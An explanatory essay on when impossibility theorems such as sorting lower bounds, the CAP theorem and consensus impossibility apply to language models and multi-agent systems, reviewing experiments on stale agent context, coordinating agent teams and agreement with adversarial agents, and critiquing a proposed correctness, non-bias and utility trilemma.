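# When impossibility theorems apply to learned systems such as language models

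## What an impossibility theorem claims, and how to test whether it applies

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system in a stated class can give a stated guarantee under stated conditions. A guarantee is a property that must hold on every input or in every run. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The CAP theorem shows that a system storing data on several machines cannot provide a certain combination of guarantees when the network between them fails. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects several dozen such results that bear on artificial intelligence, and finds that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

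Researchers have applied several of these theorems to language models, sometimes in strong terms. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes many of the models' observed failures as "inevitable consequences of computability, finite information, and sample constraints". Whether that is right depends on which systems fail, at which tasks, on which inputs and how often, and the word "inevitable" doesn't specify these.

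A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. A language model is a learned system that maps a text (the prompt) to a probability distribution over continuations, and a further rule then picks the output from that distribution. The choice is deterministic, meaning that the same prompt always yields the same output, if the rule always takes the most probable continuation, but outputs can differ between runs if the rule draws at random according to the probabilities. Many theorems cover only deterministic systems. If the output is random, "fails on this input" has to become "fails on this input with at least probability p", which usually takes a new proof.

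### The four parts, in a small example

An impossibility theorem has four parts: a class of systems, the conditions those systems face, the properties they are supposed to have, and the quantifiers, meaning the order in which "for every" and "there is" occur. The usual pattern is

$$\forall A \in \mathcal{C}\;\; \exists x \in X:\;\; \neg P(A, x)$$

This means that for every system $A$ in the class $\mathcal{C}$, the conditions $X$ allow some input or run $x$ on which $A$ lacks the property $P$. Often $P$ combines several properties. If it combines three, and any two of them can hold together, the result is a trilemma.

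Sorting gives an example small enough to check by hand. A comparison sort is a program that sorts items and can find out about them only by comparing two at a time. The theorem is that every deterministic comparison sort needs at least 16 comparisons on some order of eight distinct items.

The proof works by counting. Eight items have $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement to sort it. A deterministic sorter's rearrangement depends only on the sequence of yes-or-no answers it receives, and 15 comparisons can produce at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ such sequences. So at least two orders produce identical answers, the sorter rearranges both in the same way, and at least one comes out wrong. The lower bound for $n$ items is $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons, which for eight items is about 15.3 and rounds up to 16. Some sorters do sort eight items with 16 comparisons.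 A proof of this form is an indistinguishability argument. The system receives the same information in two situations that need different responses, so it must fail in at least one of them.

Here the class is the deterministic comparison sorts, the conditions are that the input is eight distinct items in any order, and the property is sorting correctly within 15 comparisons. A small change to any of these can make the theorem fail. The lecture notes *Comparison-based Lower Bounds for Sorting* describe a sorter that only has to put the smaller half of the items before the larger half. Several rearrangements of the same list then count as correct, so the counting argument no longer works, and a method exists that runs in time proportional to the number of items, $n$.

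### What learning changes

Suppose we train a neural network to sort, and it can only request comparisons. Training may make it very good at choosing which pair to compare next, but the network is still a deterministic comparison sort. The proof applies to every such sort, however it was produced, so the network also needs at least 16 comparisons for some order of eight items.

The $n \log n$ lower bound for comparison sorts doesn't apply to algorithms outside that class. Counting sort, which involves no training, can sort exam marks between 0 and 100 without comparing any two of them, by tallying how often each mark occurs and reading off the tallies in order. Sato and Matsui (2024), in *PCF Learned Sort*, do something similar with a learned component. Their algorithm fits a simple model to a sample of the numbers to estimate what fraction of the list lies below any given value. It uses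 the estimate to put each number into a bucket near its final place, then repeats the procedure inside each bucket. They prove that the expected running time grows as $n \log\log n$, provided that the numbers are independent draws from a distribution whose density is neither zero nor unbounded anywhere in its range.

Sato and Matsui's algorithm avoids the classical bound by reading the values of the numbers, which a comparison sort may not do. Counting sort avoids it in the same way without any learning, so it would be misleading to report this result as machine learning beating the bound. When the buckets come out too uneven, the algorithm falls back on a standard sort, so its worst-case running time is still $n \log n$.

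Language models are already used in comparison sorting. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) studies search systems in which a classical algorithm chooses pairs of documents and a language model judges which of the two better fits a query. These systems are comparison sorts, so the bound on comparisons holds as long as the judgments are consistent. But money and time are spent on calls to the model, and one call can carry several comparisons. With two comparisons per call, each call has four possible results, and the minimum from the counting argument is only 8 calls for eight items. Heapsort needed the fewest calls of the algorithms tested when each call carried one comparison, but with two per call, Quicksort needed 44% fewer calls than Heapsort. The judgments may also well be inconsistent. If a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, there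 is no correct order to find, and the theorem's conditions do not hold.

### Worst case and average case

Worst-case performance is performance on the least favourable input, while average-case performance is the average over the inputs that occur. The theorem above concerns the worst case, so by itself it doesn't rule out the bad order turning up only once in 40,320 lists.

*Comparison-based Lower Bounds for Sorting* proves that sorting also has an average-case limit. If all orders are equally likely, every deterministic comparison sort needs at least $\lfloor \log_2(n!) \rfloor$ comparisons on average, which is 15 for eight items. By the same counting argument, a sorter that stops after 15 comparisons can be right on at most 32,768 of the 40,320 orders, so it is wrong on at least 18.7% of them. Random choices do not help, because a randomised sorter picks at random among deterministic ones,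 each of which needs at least 15 comparisons on average.

But this result assumes that all orders are equally likely. Seven comparisons between neighbours are enough to confirm that a list is already sorted, so if most lists arrive that way, a sorter that checks for this first will average far fewer than 15 comparisons on the lists it receives. The purpose of training is largely to fit a system to the inputs that occur. We can therefore conclude little about a learned system from an average-case theorem unless the theorem averages over inputs like those the system receives in use.

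The no-free-lunch theorems are the extreme case. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, all learning algorithms perform equally well if every possible learning problem is equally likely. The theorems are correct, but in practice learning problems are not all equally likely.

### What such proofs are good for

Distributed computing is the study of programs that run as several separate processes and coordinate by messages or shared memory. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, reviewed more than a hundred of the field's impossibility proofs and found that they rest on a single idea: a process that receives the same information in two runs behaves the same way in both. She calls this the limitation of local knowledge.

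Her first example is from 1976. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard considered two processes that take turns using a resource and communicate through one shared variable. If the variable can take only two values, there must be two situations in which the first process is in the same internal state and reads the same value, but the second process is using the resource in one and has not asked for it in the other. The first process has to wait in the first situation and go ahead in the second, but it cannot tell them apart. A fair solution therefore needs more than two values, and Cremers and Hibbard found one with three.

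Lynch also asks what good such results are, since they don't allow computers to do anything new. Her most obvious answer is that people learn from them when to stop looking for an algorithm. She concedes that most systems developers will keep trying anyway, because their goals are flexible. A developer who can't have an absolute guarantee may settle for a solution that works with "sufficiently high probability". The theorem then forces the developer to state more exactly what the system achieves. This is probably the most useful way to treat impossibility theorems about language models too, since hardly anyone was promising an absolute guarantee for those models.

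A proof also exposes the assumptions a result depends on. Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete showed that certain protocols cannot deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets, if the packets carry only a bounded number of different headers. Their proof needed an extra, technical-sounding assumption that in the best case a bounded number of packets is enough to deliver each message. Lynch doubts that a network designer would have noticed the need for it. Other researchers then devised a protocol that violates the assumption and does deliver the messages. Nobody would use it, because it sends more and more packets per message as time goes on, but it proved that the theorem is false without the assumption.

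### Three ways of carrying a theorem over

Sometimes the learned system already belongs to the theorem's class, as the comparison-only network does. Applying the theorem then requires no new proof, only checking that the system is in the class and that the theorem's conditions hold.

In other cases, somebody proves the theorem again for a new class of systems, under new assumptions. For example, the extension of the sorting bound from deterministic to randomised sorters assumes that all input orders are equally likely. The old theorem's standing doesn't support the new one. The new theorem applies to a system only if the new assumptions are true of that system.

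The weakest connection to a theorem is an analogy, which transfers no proof but may suggest where to look for one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its results to Gödel's incompleteness theorems but labels the comparison a historical analogy, not a reduction or a corollary. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) presents its trilemma as a conjecture inspired by the CAP theorem. A claim that begins as an analogy can still be true, but it needs its own argument.

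### Five test questions

Five questions decide whether, and with what force, a theorem applies to a given learned system:

1. Is the system in the class?
2. Do the formal properties match the ones people want?
3. Is the bad case built separately for each system, or is it fixed in the world?
4. How often does the failure occur in use?
5. Which ways out (abstaining, asking, randomising, using tools) does the theorem exclude?

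Class membership is usually the easiest to settle, and the sorting example shows how. Formal properties are harder to judge because they tend to be named with everyday words. In *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities*, the engineer Brooker describes a system that still serves six of its seven clients during a network failure. Most engineers would call it available, but it is not available under the CAP theorem's definition. Lynch warns that someone writing a theorem can also easily make the problem statement so strong that impossibility holds for trivial reasons, for instance by requiring a system to keep granting a resource without requiring anybody to return it.

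People most often skip the question of where the bad case comes from. In the sorting theorem, it is constructed for a particular sorter. One way to prove the bound is to imagine an adversary who answers each of the sorter's comparisons without having settled on an order, always giving the answer that leaves more orders possible. Each answer then eliminates at most half of them, so after 15 answers at least two of the 40,320 remain. The order that defeats the sorter depends on which comparisons it made. No order is hard for every sorter, because a programmer can write a sorter that tries any given order first and confirms it with seven comparisons. By contrast, a prompt that omits the fact on which the answer depends is a problem for every model, and we can count how often users write such prompts.

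A 2024 dispute was about whether an impossibility proof applied to human behaviour. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable: given examples from some source, decide whether a short program predicts the labels perfectly or whether no short program does noticeably better than chance. A learner that worked on every source that can be sampled efficiently would solve this problem, so there is no such learner. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the claim is about one source, human behaviour in human situations, while the proof is about arbitrary sources. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess),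 and nobody has shown that it is among the unlearnable sources.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human-like intelligence" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics still holds without any changes, yet neural networks have learned that task. The same substitution works even for telling bright images from dark ones. This seems decisive against the proof, but it does not show that the conclusion is false, and Guerzhoy says he has not shown that learning from human behaviour is tractable.

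A theorem may give no information about how often a failure occurs in use, which is partly an empirical matter. For example, a proof that some source is unlearnable doesn't rule out a failure rate of zero on the one source that matters. Other theorems do set a minimum failure rate. A sorter limited to 15 comparisons fails at least 18.7% of the time on evenly shuffled eight-item lists.

An impossibility theorem may not apply to a system that can take actions the theorem rules out. *Notes on the Lower Bound for Sorting with Comparisons* lists what the sorter must not do: take random actions, read a file, ask the user questions, open a network connection or look at the time. These exclusions don't limit a textbook algorithm, but a language model in use may do any of these things, and it may also decline to answer.

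In the sorting example, a sorter limited to 15 comparisons never gives a wrong order if it may abstain whenever more than one order is still possible. If it follows a plan that would finish in 16, at most two orders remain after the fifteenth comparison, and one question to a user who can tell them apart is enough to identify the correct one. Randomising helps much less, because however the sorter randomises, there is at least one order that it gets wrong with probability at least 18.7%. A sorter with a tool that reads the numerical values is no longer in the class that the theorem covers.

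## The CAP theorem and systems built from language-model agents

Online services usually keep copies of their data on several servers, so that one server can take over when another fails and users can reach a copy nearby. In a 2000 talk, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that such a service has to trade off three properties. Consistency means that every server answers as a single up-to-date copy would, and availability means that every request gets an answer. Partition tolerance means that the service keeps working when the network splits into groups of servers that cannot reach each other. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved one formal version of this conjecture, now called the CAP theorem. The theorem covers every algorithm, so it also applies to language models that run in the kind of system it describes.

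### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a very simple service, a register. A register is one stored value that clients can read or overwrite by sending a request to any of the servers. The definitions are as follows:

- Atomic consistency, also called linearizability, requires each read or write to appear to take effect at a single instant between the request and the response. To the clients, it looks as if one server handled all requests one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must therefore return the new value, unless another write has replaced it.
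- Availability requires every request that reaches a working server to get a response eventually. There is no time limit.
- The network is asynchronous, which means that a message may take arbitrarily long, and it may lose any number of messages.

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) reproduces the 2002 statement that, in such a network, no algorithm can implement a register that is both atomic and available in every run, including runs in which messages are lost.

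The proof is an indistinguishability argument. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, give it for any number of servers, but two are enough:

1. The network loses every message between server $p_1$ and server $p_2$.
2. A client asks $p_1$ to write a value. Availability obliges $p_1$ to respond although it cannot reach $p_2$, so it confirms the write.
3. After the confirmation, another client asks $p_2$ to read the register. Availability obliges $p_2$ to respond too.
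4. Now compare two runs that differ only in the value written, which is $v_1$ in the first and $v_2$ in the second. Atomic consistency requires $p_2$ to return $v_1$ in the first run and $v_2$ in the second.
5. But $p_2$ has received exactly the same messages in both runs. It responds in the same way in both, and in at least one of them the response is wrong.

The only way for $p_2$ to avoid a wrong response is never to respond.

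Step 5 assumes that $p_2$ is deterministic, which most language models are not as people use them. With a small change, the argument also works for random systems. If $p_2$ draws its response at random, it returns $v_1$ with the same probability $q$ in both runs. It then fails with probability at least $1-q$ in the first run and at least $q$ in the second, and one of these numbers is at least one half. With $k$ possible values instead of two, $p_2$ fails in some run with probability at least $1 - 1/k$.

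The wrong response can occur even if every message eventually arrives. Because $p_2$ cannot distinguish a slow message from a lost one and has to respond at some point, it may respond before the messages reach it. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a service therefore cannot guarantee consistency even when there is no partition.

They contrast the register with a service that returns $\pi$ to 100 decimal places. Each server can compute the answer alone, and the correct response is the same in every run, so step 4 of the proof fails. The theorem applies only where the right answer on one side of the network depends on information that arrives on the other side.

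### Safety, liveness and "two out of three"

Distributed computing sorts guarantees into safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A safety property is violated at a specific moment in a run, but at any moment a liveness property may still be satisfied later. Consistency is a safety property and availability is a liveness property. A server can guarantee consistency alone by never responding, or availability alone by immediately returning whatever value it has. Gilbert and Lynch regard the CAP theorem as an example of the general fact that no algorithm can guarantee both safety and liveness in an unreliable system.

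Brewer's original slogan was that a system can have at most two of the three properties. This makes them sound like three options on a menu, but consistency and availability are properties of an algorithm, while the possibility of a partition is a fact about the network. Kleppmann therefore finds it misleading to describe an algorithm as providing partition tolerance, and prefers to describe it as assuming that partitions may occur. A designer who picks consistency and availability hasn't stopped any cables from failing. Of the four parts of an impossibility theorem, the partition belongs to the conditions rather than to the properties. The accurate form is a conditional,

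$$P \Rightarrow \neg (C \wedge A)$$

which means that if partitions can occur, no algorithm guarantees both consistency and availability.

Brewer himself called the slogan misleading in 2012. He argued that partitions are rare, so a system usually has no reason to give up consistency or availability. During a partition, it can choose differently for different operations, data or users. He recommended that systems detect the partition, restrict some operations while it lasts and repair the inconsistencies afterwards. For example, an online shop can accept an order during the partition and charge the card once its servers reconnect. Brewer also held that all three properties are matters of degree. Treating them this way is sensible engineering advice, but Kleppmann calls it a rule of thumb and points out that it contradicts the formal version, in which a guarantee either holds in every run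 or doesn't hold.

### How much the theorem rules out

Kleppmann also found that the 2002 theorem rules out less than people think. Its definition of availability has no time limit, so if every partition eventually ends, a server can wait until then, respond correctly, and still count as available. A known algorithm does this. The theorem therefore holds only if partitions may last forever. But a partition that lasts forever also makes eventual consistency impossible, which is the much weaker guarantee that all copies agree sooner or later once clients stop writing. People usually cite CAP to explain why a database offers only eventual consistency, but the theorem as stated doesn't distinguish it from the stronger guarantee. The definition of availability also requires responses only from working servers, so an algorithm that crashes all its servers counts as available.

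Kleppmann fixes this by considering only runs in which every message eventually arrives, although the servers cannot know in advance that this will happen. By the slow-message argument above, an algorithm that always responds still cannot be atomic in all of these runs, but it can be eventually consistent in all of them by sending every write to every server. He considers this difference the key result of CAP, but calls it "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result".

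He would rather ask how long an operation has to take when a message takes time $d$ to cross the network. Other researchers had already proved the lower bounds, most of them before CAP:

| Guarantee | What clients can rely on | Time for a write | Time for a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | The service behaves like a single copy, in real time | Grows with $d$ | Grows with $d$ |
| Sequential consistency | Everyone sees the same order of operations, possibly late | Grows with $d$ | Independent of $d$ |
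| Causal consistency | Nobody sees an effect before its cause | Independent of $d$ | Independent of $d$ |

Under sequential consistency, the time for a read and the time for a write must add up to at least $d$, so a designer can make either one fast, but not both. Causal consistency is roughly the strongest guarantee that never requires waiting for the network. A calendar on a phone can provide it while the phone is offline in a tunnel, whereas a linearizable calendar would have to stop working until the phone reconnected. Linearizability also makes a service slower when nothing has failed. Daniel Abadi's PACELC adds this trade-off between consistency and latency to the one in CAP.

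Brooker makes a more practical objection. In most cloud services, a load balancer would redirect the unserved seventh client in his example to the side of the network with the majority of the servers, so all seven clients would have both consistency and availability. He concludes that CAP, though not wrong, is "nearly irrelevant" to engineers who build such services. Rerouting only works if the client can still reach the majority side. Phones in lifts and remote sensors often can't, and Brooker thinks CAP matters for these systems.

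Engineers who face the trade-off give up part of one guarantee or the other. Gilbert and Lynch describe Chubby, a Google service for locks and small files, which is always consistent but becomes unavailable if a partition separates its servers. Web caches always return a page, but it may be out of date. An airline can rely on old seat counts while a plane is nearly empty and require fresher ones as it fills up. A shop can tolerate occasional errors in shopping carts while keeping billing records strictly consistent.

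### Two agents and one booking record

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and receives the results as text. Suppose a travel company runs one agent in Lisbon and one in Oslo, each on its own machine with its own copy of a record of the date of a customer's ferry crossing. After the link between the machines fails, the customer asks the Lisbon agent to move the crossing from Friday to another day, and the agent confirms the change. A few minutes later, a hotel asks the Oslo agent which night the customer needs a room.

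The theorem applies directly to the two agents. The customer may have chosen Saturday or Sunday, and these two possibilities are the two runs of the proof. The Oslo agent receives the same text in both: the old date, the hotel's question and perhaps an error message about the link. A larger model, better training or longer reasoning wouldn't help, because those too would be the same in both runs.

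The Oslo agent can name a day and risk being wrong, or it can reply that it doesn't know. Abstaining protects consistency, but it counts as unavailability, however helpfully the agent phrases it, because a read has to return the value of the record. The company could instead require each agent to get the other's acknowledgement before confirming a change, but then the customer in Lisbon would have to wait. Or it could add a third machine and require two of the three to take part in every read and every change. Two machines that can still reach each other would then keep working, and only the isolated one would have to stop.

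A learned system may guess well. If 95% of customers who move a Friday crossing choose Saturday, an agent that always says "Saturday" is wrong in only 5% of these cases. This doesn't contradict the one half from the proof, which is about the less favourable of the two runs. Here that is the run in which the customer chose Sunday, where the agent is always wrong. The agent only has to guess when somebody asks during an outage about a record that has changed since the outage began, so its failure rate in use depends mostly on the network. Tools may also help by keeping the two sides connected. If the Oslo agent can telephone the Lisbon office, the theorem only applies once the telephone link fails too.

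CAP doesn't apply to a single model answering one prompt, because there is no register and no second server for the model to lose contact with. The model may still get a date wrong, but for other reasons. However, a prompt that leaves out a fact puts the model in a position similar to $p_2$'s, and Venugopal bases the trilemma on this similarity.

### Stale copies without a partition

Agents also use outdated information even when the network is working. According to *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, a position paper from March 2026, nobody had yet formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. A few months later, Khan (2026) supplied definitions for one model of such systems in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In this model, an agent reads some shared values, spends seconds or minutes generating text, and then writes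 its result. If another agent changes one of those values in the meantime, the result is based on outdated data. Khan calls this stale generation and notes that database researchers have long known about the same kind of error in other settings.

In tests with real models, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. The rate depends heavily on how agents share their work, and Khan built the workloads at both extremes to produce those results, so the figures don't estimate how often the error happens in practice. Two standard database techniques prevent it. The first, locking, makes other agents wait until one has finished. It used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second checks before each write whether the data has changed, and discards the result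 if it has. It used about 8% more tokens on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. Khan's proofs assume that a model always produces the same output from the same input, so they only partly cover models that choose their output by random sampling.

A single agent can have the same problem with its own context, the text that the model receives at each step. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says that the order doesn't qualify, because its context still contains the old number.

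To measure this, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions that require facts from several documents. They falsified some of the facts, let the agent read them, and then immediately restored the originals. With no further help, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. A notice that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31, so the agents often failed to act on the notice. Liu and colleagues then used a program that tracks where each passage in the context came from and updates or removes it when the source changes. With this program, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly, as they did when nobody had tampered with the files.

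CAP doesn't explain the original failures, since the agent could have read the file again at any time. The repair also depends on access to the file, because the program detects every change by monitoring the one tool used for all edits in the test. If somebody edited the file on a machine that the program couldn't reach, the agent would get no notice and would be in the same position as the one in Oslo.

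Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, studied agents that write to the same files. They gave teams of up to five agents twenty small programming tasks, some of which depended on others. Each team used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In some teams the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and in others the agents divided up the work themselves. The self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started tasks before the ones they depended on were done. The median speed of these teams was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks.

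Self-organisation had the advantage that fast agents could pick up work a slow one hadn't got to, so the average agent waited less for the slowest (a median of 1.42 seconds instead of 2.64). Distributed computing theory also predicts this. But no theorem made the 19 test failures unavoidable, and assigning the tasks in advance was enough to prevent most of them.

### Agreement among agents

Agents that work together often have to agree on something, such as a plan or a price. In distributed computing, the simplest form of this problem is called consensus. Each process starts with a value, and a protocol must ensure that all processes that output a value output the same one (agreement), that some process started with that value (validity), and that every working process eventually outputs a value (termination). Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

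Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one process may crash. In this theorem, the network may delay messages but does not lose them. The other processes cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one. If they wait for its message, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, the message may arrive later and turn out to affect the decision. The proof starts from a situation in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of message deliveries can keep both possible indefinitely, even though no process crashes.

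The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem applies to language-model agents if they are deterministic, their messages may take arbitrarily long and one of them may crash. The first condition is easy to avoid with a randomised protocol, such as the one Michael Ben-Or published in 1983. In his protocol, processes choose between two values by exchanging their current values in rounds. A process that receives enough support for one value adopts it or, with still more support, outputs it. A process that receives too little support for either value flips a coin to choose its next one. Enough of the coins eventually fall the same way, except in a set of runs whose total probability is zero. Agreement and validity hold in every run, provided that fewer than half of the processes crash.

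Random choice helps with consensus but not with CAP, because the processes in consensus may settle on either value, whereas $p_2$ has to return the one the client wrote. Sampling makes a language model's output random, but that alone does not guarantee that a group of such models will agree. They also need rules like Ben-Or's for when to adopt a value and when to output it.

The second way around the impossibility result is to assume limits on timing. Gilbert and Lynch explain that if every message arrives within a known time, and all processes work at a known speed, a protocol can reach consensus despite any number of crashes. With up to $f$ crashes, it needs $f + 1$ rounds of messages. If these limits hold only eventually, for a long enough period, consensus is still possible as long as fewer than half of the processes crash. Most practical systems are designed for this case, and agents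 could use one of them.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents reach consensus through discussion. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each run had 4, 8 or 16 agents, and each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents saw each other's proposals and reasons, proposed a number again and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

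Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although none of the agents was faulty. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). For the larger model, mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were of liveness, meaning that time ran out before the agents agreed.

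The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson doesn't explain these failures either, because the simulated network delivers every message in the round it is sent and no agent crashes. If every agent adopted the smallest number it had seen, they would always agree after one round. The experiment therefore measures how well two small models coordinate, and stronger models may do much better.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared agents with a theorem that does apply to their set-up. It concerns Byzantine participants, which may send anything, including deliberate lies. In a network without delays where everyone can reach everyone, $N$ participants, $B$ of them Byzantine, can be guaranteed to reach agreement if and only if $N \ge 3B + 1$. The "if" half means that some algorithm works when the condition holds, and the "only if" half is an impossibility theorem.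 Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents, for which the formula permits up to 7 Byzantine ones. All the agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and the Byzantine agents had instructions to pull the others towards high or low numbers.

The honest agents often failed to agree even when the number of Byzantine agents was well below the limit. In one set of ten runs per setting, they agreed in 7 runs with no Byzantine agents, 1 with two and 3 with four. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that a prompted model will behave like one. The researchers then added a classical filter, an ordinary program that discards the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest proposals before an honest agent sees them. With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs in both Byzantine settings. Ten runs are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large,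 and a separate experiment with thirty runs per setting had similar results.

The filter kept working with more than 7 Byzantine agents, although the theorem implies that every algorithm then has some adversary that defeats it. The adversaries in the experiment proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas expect that a cleverer adversary could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

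## A proposed trilemma of correctness, non-bias and utility

Suppose a user describes two students to a language model and asks which should get a scholarship, but doesn't say whether the scholarship rewards good grades or relieves financial need. The model can name a student anyway, or it can say it needs more information. Venugopal compares this to the choice a server faces during a network partition, and conjectures that on such prompts a language model can't always be correct, unbiased and useful at the same time.

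### The conjecture and the argument for it

Venugopal writes $F_x$ for the facts and premises that a prompt $x$ explicitly provides, and $S_x$ for the set of answers that fit them. A prompt is semantically underdetermined, written $D(x)$, when this set has more than one member. Three definitions follow:

- An output $y$ is strongly correct if the premises entail it, written $F_x \models y$. This means that $y$ is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Plausibility isn't enough.
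- Strict non-bias concerns pairs of compatible answers that the premises don't rank. The model should not present either one as uniquely preferable "without stating an additional assumption". Bias here means any unsupported preference, including social prejudice but also a mere liking for one city over another.
- Utility combines relevance, informativeness, actionability and decisiveness. An output has decisive utility if it gives a concrete answer instead of only refusing or asking for clarification.

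The conjecture is

$$D(x) \Rightarrow \neg (C_{\text{strong}} \wedge NB_{\text{strict}} \wedge U_{\text{decisive}})$$

which has the same shape as the conditional form of the CAP theorem, with underdetermination in place of the partition.

The formal argument for it takes a prompt with exactly two compatible answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and premises that rank neither above the other:

1. A decisive output must be $a_1$ or $a_2$.
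2. A strictly unbiased output must be neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, because the premises support no preference.
3. No output can meet both requirements.
4. The premises entail neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, so neither of the decisive outputs is strongly correct.
5. The model can restore correctness only by adding a criterion $\theta$, so that $F_x \cup \{\theta\} \models y$. If the user didn't supply $\theta$ and nothing else justifies it, it is an unsupported preference.

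In the scholarship example, student A has a grade point average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. A rule that puts merit first selects A, and one that puts need first selects B. Venugopal also considers rules that weigh the two,

$$V_\alpha(i) = \alpha \cdot \widehat{GPA}(i) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \widehat{Need}(i)$$

where the hats mean that somebody has converted grades and need to a common scale. A high weight $\alpha$ favours A and a low one favours B, but the prompt doesn't give $\alpha$.

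Venugopal considers a reply that the information is insufficient and that the user should specify the criterion. This reply gives neither answer and introduces no hidden preference, so it scores 1 for correctness, 1 for non-bias and 0 for decisive utility. Venugopal regards it as the counterpart of a server that refuses a request during a partition rather than risk an inconsistent response.

The example is more underdetermined than Venugopal makes it, because the user has to choose the scales as well as the weight. Suppose the user replies that $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the student who ranks higher on each measure gets 1 and the other gets 0, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But if we divide the grades by 10 and count moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1, B wins by about 0.91 to 0.82.

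### Two of the properties are enough for the conflict

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) treats CAP and several similar theorems as trilemmas, in which any two of the three properties are attainable. Venugopal's properties don't fit this pattern if the possible answers exclude one another, as they do with a single scholarship that can't be split.

The premises can't entail $a_1$. If they did, $a_1$ would be true in every situation that fits the premises, and $a_2$ would be false in all of them because the answers exclude one another. But $a_2$ belongs to $S_x$, so it is true in at least one such situation. By the same reasoning, the premises can't entail $a_2$. Step 4 of the formal argument, which Venugopal introduces as an assumption, therefore follows from underdetermination and mutual exclusion.

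So a decisive answer to such a prompt can never be strongly correct, and Steps 1 to 3 show separately that it can never be unbiased. Each result holds regardless of the third property, so only correctness and non-bias might hold together.

Venugopal nevertheless splits the trilemma into three claims about pairs of properties:

1. If an output is correct and unbiased, it isn't decisive.
2. If an output is unbiased and decisive, it isn't correct.
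3. If an output is correct and decisive, it isn't unbiased.

These claims are logically equivalent, since each one only denies that all three properties hold together. They would describe three different compromises if, for each pair of properties, some output had both. But no decisive output is correct or unbiased, so the last two claims are true only because no output meets their conditions. The trilemma therefore reduces to a dilemma between committing to an answer and being correct and unbiased.

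The explanations given for the two vacuous claims obscure this because they change what the terms mean. Venugopal's example of staying neutral but losing correctness is a reply that both options are equally good. That claim may well be unsupported, but the reply picks neither option, so it isn't decisive. The example of losing non-bias is an answer that is correct under a criterion the user didn't supply, which means it isn't strongly correct.

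In Venugopal's formal argument, the conflict arises simply because non-bias rules out the outputs that decisive utility requires, which is close to the trivial kind of impossibility that Lynch warned about. The CAP proof instead derives its conflict from information that the isolated server can't have.

### Prompts with several right answers

Venugopal's definition of underdetermination allows the answers to be compatible with one another. For example, "Name a prime below 10" can be answered with 2, 3, 5 or 7. A model that replies "7" has given a concrete, correct answer. It hasn't presented 7 as preferable to the other three, so it also satisfies the definition of non-bias.

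The same thing happens when the prompt contains all the premises, so it doesn't matter that the earlier prompt lacks the arithmetic needed to derive the answer. An example is the prompt "Ana, Ben and Chloe passed the exam. Name someone who passed." The premises entail that each of them passed, so any of the three names is correct, unbiased and decisive, even though $S_x$ has three members.

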